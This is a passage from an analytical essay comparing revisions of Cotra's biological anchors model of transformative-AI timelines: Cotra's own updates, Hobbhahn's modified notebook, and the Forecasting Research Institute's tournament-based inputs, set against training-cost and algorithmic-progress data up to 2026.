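| All four | 2.0 to 3.5 OOMs smaller | 2027 to 2031 |

A user who accepted all four changes and put all the weight on this anchor would get a median much earlier than Cotra's 2040, so she must have kept substantial probability on longer horizons, larger models, or obstacles that the spreadsheet leaves out. Her views on cost also suggest this. She gave only about a 15% chance that training TAI would cost less than $10 billion. In the best guess, the largest budget passes that amount in late 2031.

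Some of her other reasons are harder to enter in the spreadsheet. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, which made her slightly more confident in the 80% chance she had given to the five anchors below evolution. Progress on some benchmarks had also been faster than forecasters expected, but the spreadsheet has no row for benchmarks, and the anchors imply little about how a model of a given size should score on them.

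Cotra also saw a reason for later dates, because she was surprised that companies had not made more money from language models. She had expected assistants that could write emails and do simple shopping, and coding tools that people liked more than OpenAI's Codex. This reason did not last long, because OpenAI released ChatGPT about four months after she published the update.

### What other people contributed

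Cotra named the people behind several of her changes.

| Change | People she thanked |
|---|---|
| Lower bar for TAI | Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and others |
| Short horizons may be enough | Carl Shulman, Daniel Kokotajlo and others |
| Progress that responds to investment | Carl Shulman for the idea, Tom Davidson for the research |

Cotra thanked them for discussion and research, not for edited copies of the spreadsheet. Kokotajlo had edited a copy and got a median of 2030, but he seems to have influenced her 2022 dates through arguments about what short horizon training could look like. Shulman, who appears in all three rows, was already in Cotra's professional circle, as were Christiano and Davidson, and she could have had the same conversations without releasing the files.

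The public files were more useful to strangers. Commenters could compare the report's 22 trillion examples with the amount of text available, quote its section on algorithms and ask whether the halving time was still right, or see which exponent Chinchilla had overturned. Cotra had already settled on her new dates when these comments came, so they tested her revision but did not cause it. Readers found the dip before 2030 without the files, by subtracting one of her published probabilities from the next.

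One commenter objected that governments might regulate AI heavily, as they had nuclear power and human cloning, a possibility that neither the files nor the revision covered. If computation is the main constraint on AI, as the model assumes, chip factories are an obvious place to apply controls, because each costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide. Cotra's report had left out events that would halt normal progress. The commenter accepted this condition on the forecast but pointed out that if regulation delayed TAI by twenty years, every forecast with that condition would look bad afterwards.

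Cotra lists her reasons in rough order of importance but doesn't say how many years most of them account for. If she had rerun the spreadsheet and shared the revised copy, a reader who rejected the lower bar, for instance, could have removed that change and seen how much of the ten-year shift remained.

### Cotra's views since 2022

Cotra's timelines continued to get shorter, although her later forecasts concern different events. In November 2023 her median forecast for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was about 2036. By mid-2025 she had compared her views with those of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who was forecasting a milestone easier to reach than TAI. Her 25% date was perhaps a year later than his and her median one or two years later, which gave her a 25% chance by about 2028 and a 50% chance by about 2031 or 2032.

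A LessWrong commenter compared these dates with the original spreadsheet, which gives 5% by 2028 and 9% to 11% by 2031 or 2032. Cotra's new probabilities were about five times higher. The comparison is loose, because the spreadsheet estimates when a developer could afford to train TAI, while her revised dates are for when a less demanding kind of AI would exist.

By 2026 Cotra was directly forecasting the automation of AI research, the step that had led her to lower her bar for TAI in 2022. On 14 January she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate this research by the end of the year, meaning that the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and its rate of progress would fall by less than 25%. In a later post she warned that when someone's timelines are only a few years long, a different definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median.

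She soon found that she had been too cautious about programming. METR, the evaluation organisation where she now works, measures an AI agent's "time horizon", the length of task it completes about half the time, based on how long the task takes a human. This differs from horizon length in the spreadsheet, which concerns feedback during training. In January Cotra had predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. In early March she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

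Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* returns to an old question about horizon length, which is whether long tasks break down into short ones. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to divide, and one that takes many person-years nearly always has to be. If AI agents can reliably do tasks of about 80 hours, some of them might manage the others and keep a project of any size going. Cotra doubted that this would work completely, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. But she no longer saw a solid trend that ruled out the automation of AI research in the near future, and a 10% chance of that by the end of 2026 again seemed about right to her.

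In November she found signs that the feedback loop described in her 2022 update had begun. Anthropic had just said in a stock market filing that it might soon meet its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold requires AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, with automation rather than extra computation as the likely cause. METR had also investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. After reading METR's public report, which she had not worked on, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her example in 2022 had assumed a much larger speedup than the threshold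 requires, with AI developers making the field ten times faster.

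## Marius Hobbhahn's modified notebook

In late 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher now at Apollo Research, edited both the notebook and the spreadsheet. He wrote down his reasons, compared four sets of inputs side by side and put his copies in a public Google folder. His best guess gave a median of 2036, sixteen years before Cotra's.

Hobbhahn had meant *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* as an entry for the FTX AI worldview prize. He says he collected his disagreements with the report before he adapted the model, and that he would have argued for longer timelines if the disagreements had supported them. One disagreement did favor longer timelines, which is some evidence that he didn't choose them to reach a date he already had in mind. But his list also includes the observation that people who work full-time with AI tend to have shorter timelines, which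 is a reason to prefer an earlier date but doesn't correspond to any input in the model.

### The four sets of inputs

| | Cotra, 2020 | Best guess | Aggressive | Independent impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time of requirements (years) | 2–3.5 | 1.3–1.6 | 1–1.3 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Halving time of compute prices (years) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Model size relative to the brain (OOMs) | +1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.2 |
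| Lifetime weight | 5% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Short horizon weight | 20% | 24% | 40% | 30% |
| Medium horizon weight | 30% | 35% | 20% | 31% |
| Long horizon weight | 15% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Evolution weight | 10% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Genome weight | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% probability by | 2032 | 2025 | Before 2025 | 2028 |
| 50% probability by | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | 2041 |
| 75% probability by | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 | 2058 |

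The last three columns are Hobbhahn's. The "independent impression" is his personal forecast, adjusted for things the model leaves out. All four sets of weights add up to 90%, so he kept Cotra's 10% for the possibility that no anchor is high enough.

As in Cotra's report, the dates mark when a developer could afford to train a transformative model. Hobbhahn guessed that building the model and seeing its economic effects would take up to four more years.

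### A model smaller than the brain

Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much computation per subjective second as the brain, or 1e16 FLOP. Hobbhahn's best guess is about a third as much as the brain, or 3e14 FLOP.

Hobbhahn argued that people learn under constraints that AI developers can avoid. A person gets only one lifetime of experience and can't learn in parallel with copies of themselves. He expected human brains to be larger than they would need to be with more data, because the extra size makes up for the shortage. He was less sure what to conclude from the brain's limited energy supply, which could mean that evolution has already made the brain very efficient and therefore harder to match.

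Cotra's figure includes a penalty of about a factor of 100 for the inefficiency of human designs. Cutting that penalty to a factor of three, while keeping the rest of her reasoning, is enough to reach Hobbhahn's figure. Neither penalty is based on direct measurements comparing brains with neural networks.

A model that is 1.5 OOMs smaller needs 2.7 OOMs less training compute, because training compute grows as model size to the power 1.8. At the rate the gap closes in the short horizon example, this moves the crossing from late 2036 to mid-2029. The genome requirement falls by only 1.5 OOMs, because its parameter count is fixed. The lifetime and evolution requirements don't change, because Cotra calculated them from brains, not model size.

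In the formula, the full saving of 2.7 OOMs depends on a smaller model also needing less data, but Hobbhahn himself expects a smaller network to match a person partly because it can learn from more data. If the amount of data stays the same, the saving is only 1.5 OOMs, and his median would come about four years later. If the smaller model needs extra data, the saving shrinks further.

### Faster algorithms and slower hardware

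Hobbhahn gave three reasons for a shorter halving time of requirements:

- Transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, seemed to be improving faster than the image classifiers Cotra had used as evidence.
- Cotra's estimate left out what he called "software for hardware": specialised AI chips and the software they make possible, compilers, and programming libraries such as PyTorch and DeepSpeed.
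- AI was starting to improve AI, for example by finding faster ways to multiply matrices, writing better prompts and helping with research.

The second reason could lead to double counting. Better compilers let a training run use a larger share of a chip's theoretical maximum, and the spreadsheet already includes that share in FLOP per dollar. Cotra had set the share at a third, so better compilers can add at most a factor of three. A user who counts this improvement as algorithmic progress should leave it out of the price row.

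The third reason describes a process that speeds up, which Hobbhahn could represent only with a rate that is faster from the start.

His halving times mean that algorithms become 54% to 70% more efficient each year. Astral Codex Ten credits him with correctly expecting faster progress than Cotra, though he had two more years of data, and puts the actual rate at 200% a year. Even the fastest rate in his aggressive setting, a halving every year, is 100%, half that estimate.

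Hobbhahn was more pessimistic than Cotra only about hardware. He expected improvements in the price and performance of graphics chips to slow down, so he lengthened the halving time from 2.5 to 2.8 years.

Hobbhahn's table has no row for the maximum improvement that algorithms can bring, and his list of main changes doesn't mention it, though the list ends with some "smaller changes" that he left to a linked document. His dates suggest that he kept Cotra's limits or something close to them. He published 2052 as his 75% point, and the simple formulas give the early or mid-2050s with those limits and the mid-2040s without them. The limits have almost no effect on his median. At his rates, the short horizon anchor reaches its limit of 2 orders of magnitude between 2033 and 2036, several years after its median requirement becomes affordable, and the medium horizon anchor doesn't reach its limit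 until 2038 at the earliest.

### The anchors that lost weight

Hobbhahn moved 16 percentage points of weight from the evolution and genome anchors to the other four. He thought the evolution anchor implausible because gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, is much more efficient than evolutionary search. Developers can also build human knowledge into a system and skip large parts of what evolution had to discover. He objected to the genome anchor because he saw no good reason to treat a byte of DNA as equivalent to a parameter.

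Cutting the evolution anchor's weight affects the date more than cutting the genome anchor's. In 2052, under Cotra's inputs, about 20% of the evolution distribution is affordable, compared with about 60% for the four anchors that gained weight. Moving seven points of weight from the evolution anchor to those four adds about three points to the total probability, which makes the date roughly two years earlier. The genome anchor becomes affordable at about the same time as the medium horizon anchor, so moving its weight changes little. Ahuja and Schmidt list the cut to 3% among the criticisms of the evolution anchor, but they don't estimate its effect on the date.

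Hobbhahn also thought Cotra's market adjustment removed too much probability from small training requirements. He found it plausible, though not likely, that a model such as GPT-5 or a third version of DeepMind's Gato could be transformative. Under what he called the "transformer TAI hypothesis", one more order of magnitude of scaling and some engineering would be enough. His aggressive setting gives about a 15% chance that TAI would be affordable before 2025.

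The smaller model lowers the short horizon requirement by 2.7 orders of magnitude, which puts roughly a fifth of the anchor's distribution in the range that the adjustment removes, compared with Cotra's 10%. Someone who accepted the adjustment would lower the anchor's weight to compensate. Hobbhahn raised it from 20% to 24%, which makes sense only if one shares his doubts about the adjustment.

### How much each change moves the median

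The next table shows the results for each anchor using his best-guess inputs, the simple formulas and a halving time of 1.45 years, the middle of his range.

| Anchor | Hobbhahn's weight | Affordable with Cotra's inputs | Affordable with Hobbhahn's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10% | 2029 | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 24% | 2037 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 35% | 2044 | 2036 |
| Genome | 1% | 2044 | 2037 |
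| Long horizon | 17% | 2062 | 2044 |
| Evolution | 3% | 2077 | 2083 |

The medium horizon anchor, which has the most weight, crosses in the same year as Hobbhahn's overall median. The long horizon anchor moves furthest, by 18 years, because most of its progress now comes before spending and algorithms reach their limits. The evolution anchor moves six years later because it gains nothing from a smaller model and, by the 2050s, depends almost entirely on hardware, which he expected to improve more slowly.

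Estimating how each change affects the overall median also requires the widths of the distributions. The figures below assume bell curves with a standard deviation of about 4 OOMs for the neural network anchors, and include a small correction so that Cotra's inputs give 2052. They could be off by a couple of years.

| Change, added to those above it | Approximate median |
|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 2052 |
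| Smaller model | 2042 |
| Faster algorithms | 2040 |
| New anchor weights | 2038 |
| Slower hardware | 2038 |
| Hobbhahn's published result | 2036 |

The smaller model accounts for about ten of the sixteen years, although its size is one of the hardest inputs to check. Faster algorithms and the new weights account for about two years each, and slower hardware offsets less than half a year. The remaining two years come from errors in the approximation or from smaller changes that he didn't list.

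These shares depend on the order of the changes. If the model stays at Cotra's size, the other three changes together bring the median forward only to about 2050. Faster algorithmic progress alone brings it forward by less than a year, because Cotra limits how much algorithms can improve. With a smaller model, the median falls before most of those limits take effect, so faster progress has a larger effect.

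### Single numbers for uncertain rates

Hobbhahn wanted distributions in place of the spreadsheet's fixed rates because he thought that single values made its output overconfident.

The effect of such distributions depends on their width. If a user is unsure of the combined rate of progress by 0.1 OOM a year, this adds an uncertainty of 1.1 OOMs after eleven years, in 2036. The neural network anchors already have a standard deviation of about 4 OOMs, so the total would rise only to 4.1 if the two uncertainties are independent. An uncertainty of 0.3 OOMs a year, wide enough to include the algorithmic progress that Astral Codex Ten later reported, would raise the total to 5.2. Errors in a rate accumulate over time, so they matter more for later dates.

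Hobbhahn couldn't enter distributions without rebuilding the spreadsheet, so he added the uncertainty by hand in his independent impression. He changed the anchor weights to allow for unknown factors, wars, pandemics and economic crises, and told readers to ignore the individual weights and look only at the final curve. He described this forecast as much more uncertain than the other two. The gap between its 10% and 75% points is slightly wider than in his best guess, at 30 years compared with 27. The adjustment mostly moved the forecast later, by three years at the 10% point, five at the median and six at the 75% point.

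Making the forecast later fits most of the factors he named, since a war or a financial crisis would probably delay TAI. It doesn't fit uncertainty about the rates, which could be too slow as easily as too fast. That uncertainty should make both early and late dates more likely, but his adjustment moved the 10% point from 2025 to 2028.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that with distributions for these inputs, a formal sensitivity analysis could have identified the rate of algorithmic progress as crucial. That would have worked only if the analysis had also varied the maximum improvements. With Cotra's maximums in place, even a halving time of one year barely moves her median, but without them the same halving time brings it forward to about 2040. An analysis that varied one input at a time would have missed this.

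### Possible errors and later views

Hobbhahn warned that he might have misunderstood the report or changed Cotra's code incorrectly. The simple formulas come within about two years of his published median, which makes a large mistake unlikely. A smaller one is still possible, for instance in how the notebook applies the market adjustment to distributions he had moved. He published his copies, so others can look for such errors.

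In December 2023 Hobbhahn added that even his aggressive setting now seemed too slow and that his median was 2030 or earlier. This date is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), so it isn't directly comparable with 2036. He said he was mostly confused about TAI, because he held conflicting beliefs about how powerful AI would affect the economy.

He also withdrew his one argument for later dates. He had measured hardware progress with 32-bit arithmetic, but developers now mostly train models with less precise numbers and on tensor cores, parts of a chip designed for multiplying matrices. When he accounted for both, he found that hardware was improving faster than Moore's law. The correction barely changes his forecast, since restoring Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years brings his best-guess median forward by less than half a year.

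Hobbhahn attributed several of his changes towards earlier dates to Kokotajlo's arguments. The two had discussed both Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's later one. Kokotajlo had also commented on the post before publication, when his median was already several years earlier than Hobbhahn's. In a later review of the post, Hobbhahn wrote that events so far seemed to have matched Kokotajlo's predictions better than his own.

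## Tournament forecasts entered into the model

Kokotajlo, Alexander and Hobbhahn all chose their own inputs and could see the dates they produced. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, took its inputs from a tournament instead. The participants had answered separate questions about chip prices, training budgets and image recognition, so they had little opportunity to choose answers that would produce a particular date for TAI. Entering their median answers moved the model's median date to about 2090.

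FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 169 forecasters. Some were experts on existential risk or on a particular threat, such as nuclear war or AI. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. FRI's post *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its post *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reverses the numbers. The discrepancy doesn't affect the model, because only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the three questions that FRI used.

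Participants worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and could earn bonuses for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views on the main risks.

### From questions to spreadsheet rows

FRI and the researcher Rose Hadshar copied Cotra's spreadsheet and replaced five of its inputs with the superforecasters' answers.

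| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4e17 | 7e17 | 1.5e18 | 3.6e17 |
| Halving time of compute prices (years) | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Doubling time of that spending (years) | 2 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Halving time of requirements (years) | 2–3.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

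The last three columns come from the superforecasters. All other inputs are Cotra's, including the anchor weights, the 2020 training requirement and the limits on spending, prices and algorithmic progress. The tournament had no question about how much computation TAI would need.

None of the three questions matched a row of the spreadsheet exactly. The first was about the lowest price of a given amount of computing speed by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, and the second was about spending on computation in the largest AI experiment by the same dates. FRI used the 2024 answers as the starting values for 2025 and inferred the two growth rates from the change between 2024 and 2050. It then applied those rates until 2100.

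FRI had to extrapolate further for the halving time of requirements. In the third question, forecasters estimated how much more efficiently researchers would be able to train an image classifier by 2024 and 2030, compared with AlexNet. FRI used the six years of expected progress on this one narrow task to set a rate for all six anchors over 75 years.

FRI's comparison gives Cotra's doubling time for spending as 2.5 years, but the table above and the calculations below use 2 years, the value in her template. She expected the cost of the final training run to grow a hundredfold in 15 years, to about $100 billion by 2040. That is a doubling every 2.26 years, which she rounded to "about two years".

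A single growth rate also distorts the superforecasters' answers. Their median forecast for spending on the largest run was $35 million by the end of 2024 and about $100 million by 2030, and the 8.4-year doubling time implies a forecast of about $300 million by 2050. They therefore expected spending to double roughly every four years until 2030, and every twelve or thirteen years after that. The spreadsheet's constant rate gives only a little over $50 million for 2030, about half their forecast.

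Kokotajlo, who had reviewed FRI's post, worked forwards from the most aggressive inputs and complained that even those forecasters expected the largest training run in 2032 to cost only $140 million. Josh Rosenberg of FRI pointed out that the aggressive forecast for 2030 was $250 million. Kokotajlo apologised for the error but still thought the number was far too low.

### What came out

| TAI affordable by | Cotra, 2020 | Median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
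|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Median date | 2052 | About 2090 | About 2065 | After 2100 |

Each forecaster gave a range for every question. The aggressive inputs combine the group's medians for the optimistic end of each range (the lowest plausible prices, the largest budgets and the fastest algorithmic progress). The conservative inputs use the opposite ends. FRI treats the two results as the bounds of a 90% confidence interval, but the true interval is probably narrower because the inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction unless they are closely linked.

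The aggressive column also shows that spending matters most. Its prices start lower than Cotra's and fall almost as fast, and its algorithms improve faster, but because its spending is lower, its probability by 2050 is still 14 points below hers. FRI likewise found that the doubling time of spending was the largest source of the difference, followed by the halving time of prices.

FRI repeated the exercise with the experts' answers. Their forecasts were generally about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's, but the model gave similar results except for the experts' most aggressive set. That set gave a 51% probability by 2050, the only tournament result above Cotra's. The expert group included specialists in nuclear weapons, biosecurity and climate change, because only five or six AI specialists had answered the relevant questions.

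With the superforecasters' median inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, but the superforecasters themselves put the chance at 3.75% in a survey at the end of the tournament. The survey counted any year of more than 15% growth in the world economy as TAI, a less demanding definition than Cotra's, which implies growth of about 32% a year. FRI thought that most of the superforecasters would reject some of the model's assumptions. Their survey answers also weren't fully consistent, since they gave a 3% chance of growth above 15% by 2100, which is lower than the chance they gave for 2070.

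### The short horizon anchor again

With Cotra's inputs, the short horizon anchor's median requirement becomes affordable in late 2036. The same calculation with the tournament's median inputs starts from a much smaller amount of affordable compute:

7e17 FLOP per dollar × $35 million = 2.5e25 FLOP in 2025

The median requirement of 1e31 FLOP is about 400,000 times larger, a gap of 18.6 doublings. Better algorithms close 6.6 of these by late 2035, when they reach their limit of 2 orders of magnitude. The other 12 come from lower prices and larger budgets, which together add only 0.36 doublings a year. That takes 33 years from 2025, so the requirement is met in early 2058.

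The next table replaces Cotra's inputs separately and in combination.

| Inputs taken from the tournament | Median becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | Late 2036 |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | Early 2036 |
| Halving time of prices | Mid-2038 |
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | Late 2040 |
| Doubling time of spending | Early 2042 |
| Halving time of requirements | Mid-2034 |
| Both spending inputs | Late 2049 |
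| Everything except the spending inputs | Early 2035 |
| All five | Early 2058 |

If a user keeps Cotra's budgets and takes everything else from the tournament, the crossing comes more than a year earlier than hers. The superforecasters' later crossing for this anchor is therefore due entirely to their spending forecasts.

The separate effects of the five changes add up to a delay of 8 years, but together the changes cause a delay of 21 years. When budgets hardly grow, the crossing moves past the point where algorithms stop improving, and every remaining factor of ten takes about nine years. Without the limit on algorithmic progress, the crossing would come in late 2043.

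The limit also explains why the outputs barely changed when FRI lengthened the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years. FRI made this adjustment because Cotra had expected progress towards TAI to be slower, by the same proportion, than progress on narrow tasks such as image recognition. For the short horizon anchor, the slower rate delays the limit from 2035 to 2043, which is still well before 2058.

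The medium horizon crossing moves even further, from 2044 to 2081, and the long horizon and evolution medians don't become affordable until after 2100. A user who expects TAI to need much less computation would see a smaller change. For example, a requirement that becomes affordable in 2030 with Cotra's price, spending and short horizon inputs becomes affordable in about 2035 with the tournament's inputs.

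### Why the superforecasters expected small budgets

Superforecasters with low estimates mostly took the cost of training runs at the time and multiplied it by a modest factor. One team thought the cost had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Those with higher estimates reasoned more like Cotra, asking how quickly spending could reach the limits of company or government budgets.

The arguments for low spending were sensible in 2022. Meta and Google were cutting costs, and DeepMind's Chinchilla results suggested that developers would run short of text before they could make good use of much larger models. One team inferred that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. Others expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to reduce the cost of each run, or thought developers would build AI systems from separately trained parts. Cotra had also become more doubtful that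 anyone would spend $1 billion on a run by 2025, because a market downturn had hit technology companies hard.

The superforecasters may also have overlooked secret projects. The question covered unreleased models, but *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* found no mention of them in the teams' explanations. Cotra's guess about unreleased runs would raise $35 million at most eightfold, to $280 million, which is still slightly below her conservative setting.

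Poor data was part of the problem with the hardware question. Five of the eight forecasters on one team had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and predicted future prices higher than those already available. The question also asked about retail prices, whereas Cotra's revised figure for 2025, 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar, accounted for the discounts large companies get.

Discussion led the experts to lower their spending forecasts, which had started much higher than the superforecasters'. The superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. The experts' final median for 2024 was $60 million, according to a companion post by FRI and Hadshar. In that post, they put the same tournament answers into the Direct Approach, Epoch AI's timelines model, and again the main difference was in spending. Epoch AI assumed growth of 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' answers implied 6% to 11%. The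 superforecasters predicted faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but mostly slower progress than Epoch AI did.

### Hadshar's own choice of inputs

In a separate post, Hadshar judged whose forecasts were more plausible, using the arguments each side had given and doing no independent research. She disclosed that she had worked with FRI since November 2022, which could have biased her, and that she wrote in a personal capacity without FRI's review. She favoured Cotra on four of the five inputs, so the result shows no obvious bias towards her employer.

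| Input | Closer to the truth, in her view | Her best guess |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | Cotra | 6e18 |
| Halving time of prices | Cotra | 2.6 years |
| Largest run in 2025 | Cotra | $650 million |
| Doubling time of spending | Cotra | 3 years |
| Halving time of requirements | Superforecasters | 1.3–2.3 years |

On hardware, Hadshar thought both starting values were too low and instead extrapolated from Epoch AI's estimate for the best chips then available. The long-term rate depended on whether new technologies, such as optical computing, would make computation much cheaper, and she had no firm view on that. She gave the superforecasters' median little weight because their near-term forecasts already looked wrong, and instead used their most aggressive figure, which is close to Cotra's.

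She found the superforecasters' spending forecasts "much too conservative" and Cotra's slightly too aggressive. Her own figure of $650 million is halfway between Cotra's best-guess and conservative settings, a choice she called somewhat arbitrary. She lengthened the doubling time to three years because she doubted that companies would have such a clear incentive to build a transformative model, and because she saw spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program as an upper bound.

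Kokotajlo had pointed Hadshar to research by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who found that the computation needed for image recognition was halving every nine months, faster than in Cotra's sources. Hadshar still accepted Cotra's argument that narrow tasks improve faster than general ones, so she shortened the halving times for algorithmic progress by 35%.

Hadshar's inputs gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2050, compared with 46% in Cotra's original. For the short horizon anchor, they bring the crossing forward from late 2036 to early 2034. Most of the change comes from the price of computation, where Hadshar's starting value is 15 times Cotra's first estimate. Cotra had already corrected most of that error in 2022, and that correction alone moves the original model's median to 2047. Hadshar's inputs therefore lead to nearly the same forecast as Cotra's corrected ones.

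Hadshar did not adopt 53% as her own forecast because she had not formed a view on the training requirement. Kokotajlo argued in the comments that the training requirement was the input that mattered, and that changing it alone could give a median of 2030. Hadshar agreed that it mattered more, but replied that the tournament's inputs move the median by about forty years for anyone who accepts Cotra's distribution.

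### What the largest runs actually cost

The superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for the end of 2024 was too low, but the size of the error depends on how one counts the cost of a training run. One method adds the cost of electricity to a portion of the hardware's cost, based on the share of its useful life that the run uses up. The other uses the price of renting the same chips from a cloud provider.

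| Model | Released | Hardware and energy | Rental prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $40 million | $79 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | $30 million | $192 million |
| Grok-2 | 2024 | – | $107 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | – | $170 million |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | – | $400 million |

The hardware and energy figures come from the study behind Epoch AI's summary of rising training costs. *Charted* lists the rental figures for the first four models, and Voronoi's *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training* attributes the Gemini Ultra rental figure to the 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The GPT-4.5 figure is from Epoch AI, which counted training runs for models released up to March 2025 as part of OpenAI's 2024 spending. Some of that training may have happened after the forecast's deadline.

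The superforecasters' estimate of $35 million for 2024 looks close by the first method, but OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so spending had already passed the estimate in the year they made it. Rental prices are also the better comparison for the spreadsheet, because Cotra based her FLOP per dollar on the cost of renting a chip. At rental prices, every model in the table cost more than $70 million, the superforecasters' most aggressive figure.

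Cotra's $1 billion forecast was too high by almost the same factor as the superforecasters' median was too low, since Gemini Ultra's $192 million is about 5.5 times their median and a little under a fifth of her figure. If GPT-4.5 counts, she was much closer, because her figure was 2.5 times too high and theirs was 11 times too low. Publicly known runs still seem to have been below $1 billion in mid-2026. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars, by July 2026.

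The superforecasters' estimate for 2050 was also soon exceeded. Their median implied that the largest training run that year would cost about $300 million. Epoch AI estimates by both methods that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million to train.

With the tournament's inputs, a developer can afford only 2.5e25 FLOP in 2025, half the 5e25 that Epoch AI estimates Google used to train Gemini Ultra two years earlier. Replacing the $35 million with $192 million and keeping the other tournament inputs moves the short horizon crossing from 2058 to 2051. The remaining delay comes mostly from the slow growth in spending.

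The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the same tendency on four measures of AI ability, though it does not give a result for training costs. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and subject experts had given them 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

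Across all the scored questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. For training costs, the extrapolated figure depends a good deal on which trend is used. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020. If costs had then grown 2.4 times a year, the rate Epoch AI later measured, they would have reached about $150 million by 2024. If they had doubled every six months, as Cotra assumed they would until 2025, they would have reached about $1.2 billion.

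## Checking the inputs against events up to 2026

Later events can test other inputs besides training costs. Cotra entered prices, spending and algorithmic progress in separate rows, so by 2025 anyone could compare each row with several years of data without waiting to see when TAI arrives. Such checks are rare. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge its methods. They recommended comparing influential models with outcomes as evidence comes in.

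### The growth rates

In 2025 John Crox made this kind of comparison for a different model, which Tom Davidson had built on Cotra's work and Open Philanthropy had published in 2023. Crox replaced the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. In a February 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used Crox's work to judge Cotra's forecast as well.

Both writers combine the trends into "effective compute", which is the computation used in a training run multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The table gives yearly growth factors. The middle column follows from Cotra's best-guess inputs, and the last column gives Epoch AI's measurements, mostly as Crox and Alexander report them.

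| Growth per year | Cotra, after 2025 | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.35 to 1.6 times |
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4 times | 2.4 to 2.6 times |
| Computation in the largest run | 1.9 times | 3.6 to 5 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2 to 1.4 times | About 3 times |
| Effective compute | 2.3 to 2.6 times | 10.7 to 12 times |

Alexander thought Cotra was close on prices and spending but badly wrong on algorithms. The table supports him on prices, but whether he is right about spending depends on the period. Cotra expected the cost of the largest training run to double every six months until 2025 and every two years after that. The first rate was faster than the trend Epoch AI measured, and the second is much slower.

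Alexander also lists the length of training runs as a factor that Cotra ignored. Developers have been running their chips for longer, which increases the computation in a run without any new hardware. But spending in Cotra's spreadsheet means the cost of the run at rental prices, which already rises with the run's length. Adding a separate row for run length would count that growth twice.

Her assumption that a whole project would cost five times as much as its final training run looks less secure. Crox pointed out that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computation in 2024, around 17 times the estimated cost of training GPT-4.5. Much of that money paid for serving customers and for other research, so the two ratios don't measure quite the same thing. But if 17 is closer to the truth, a project with a budget of 5% of GDP could spend only about 0.3% of GDP on its final run, not 1%.

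### Where the figure of 3.6 comes from

According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better each year, while the real figure was 10.7. The first number doesn't match the spreadsheet. After 2025, Cotra's prices, spending and algorithms multiply to

1.32 × 1.41 × 1.41 = 2.6

for the anchors with the fastest algorithmic progress, and to slightly less for the others. Crox gives about 2.5 for Davidson's original model, which is close to this.

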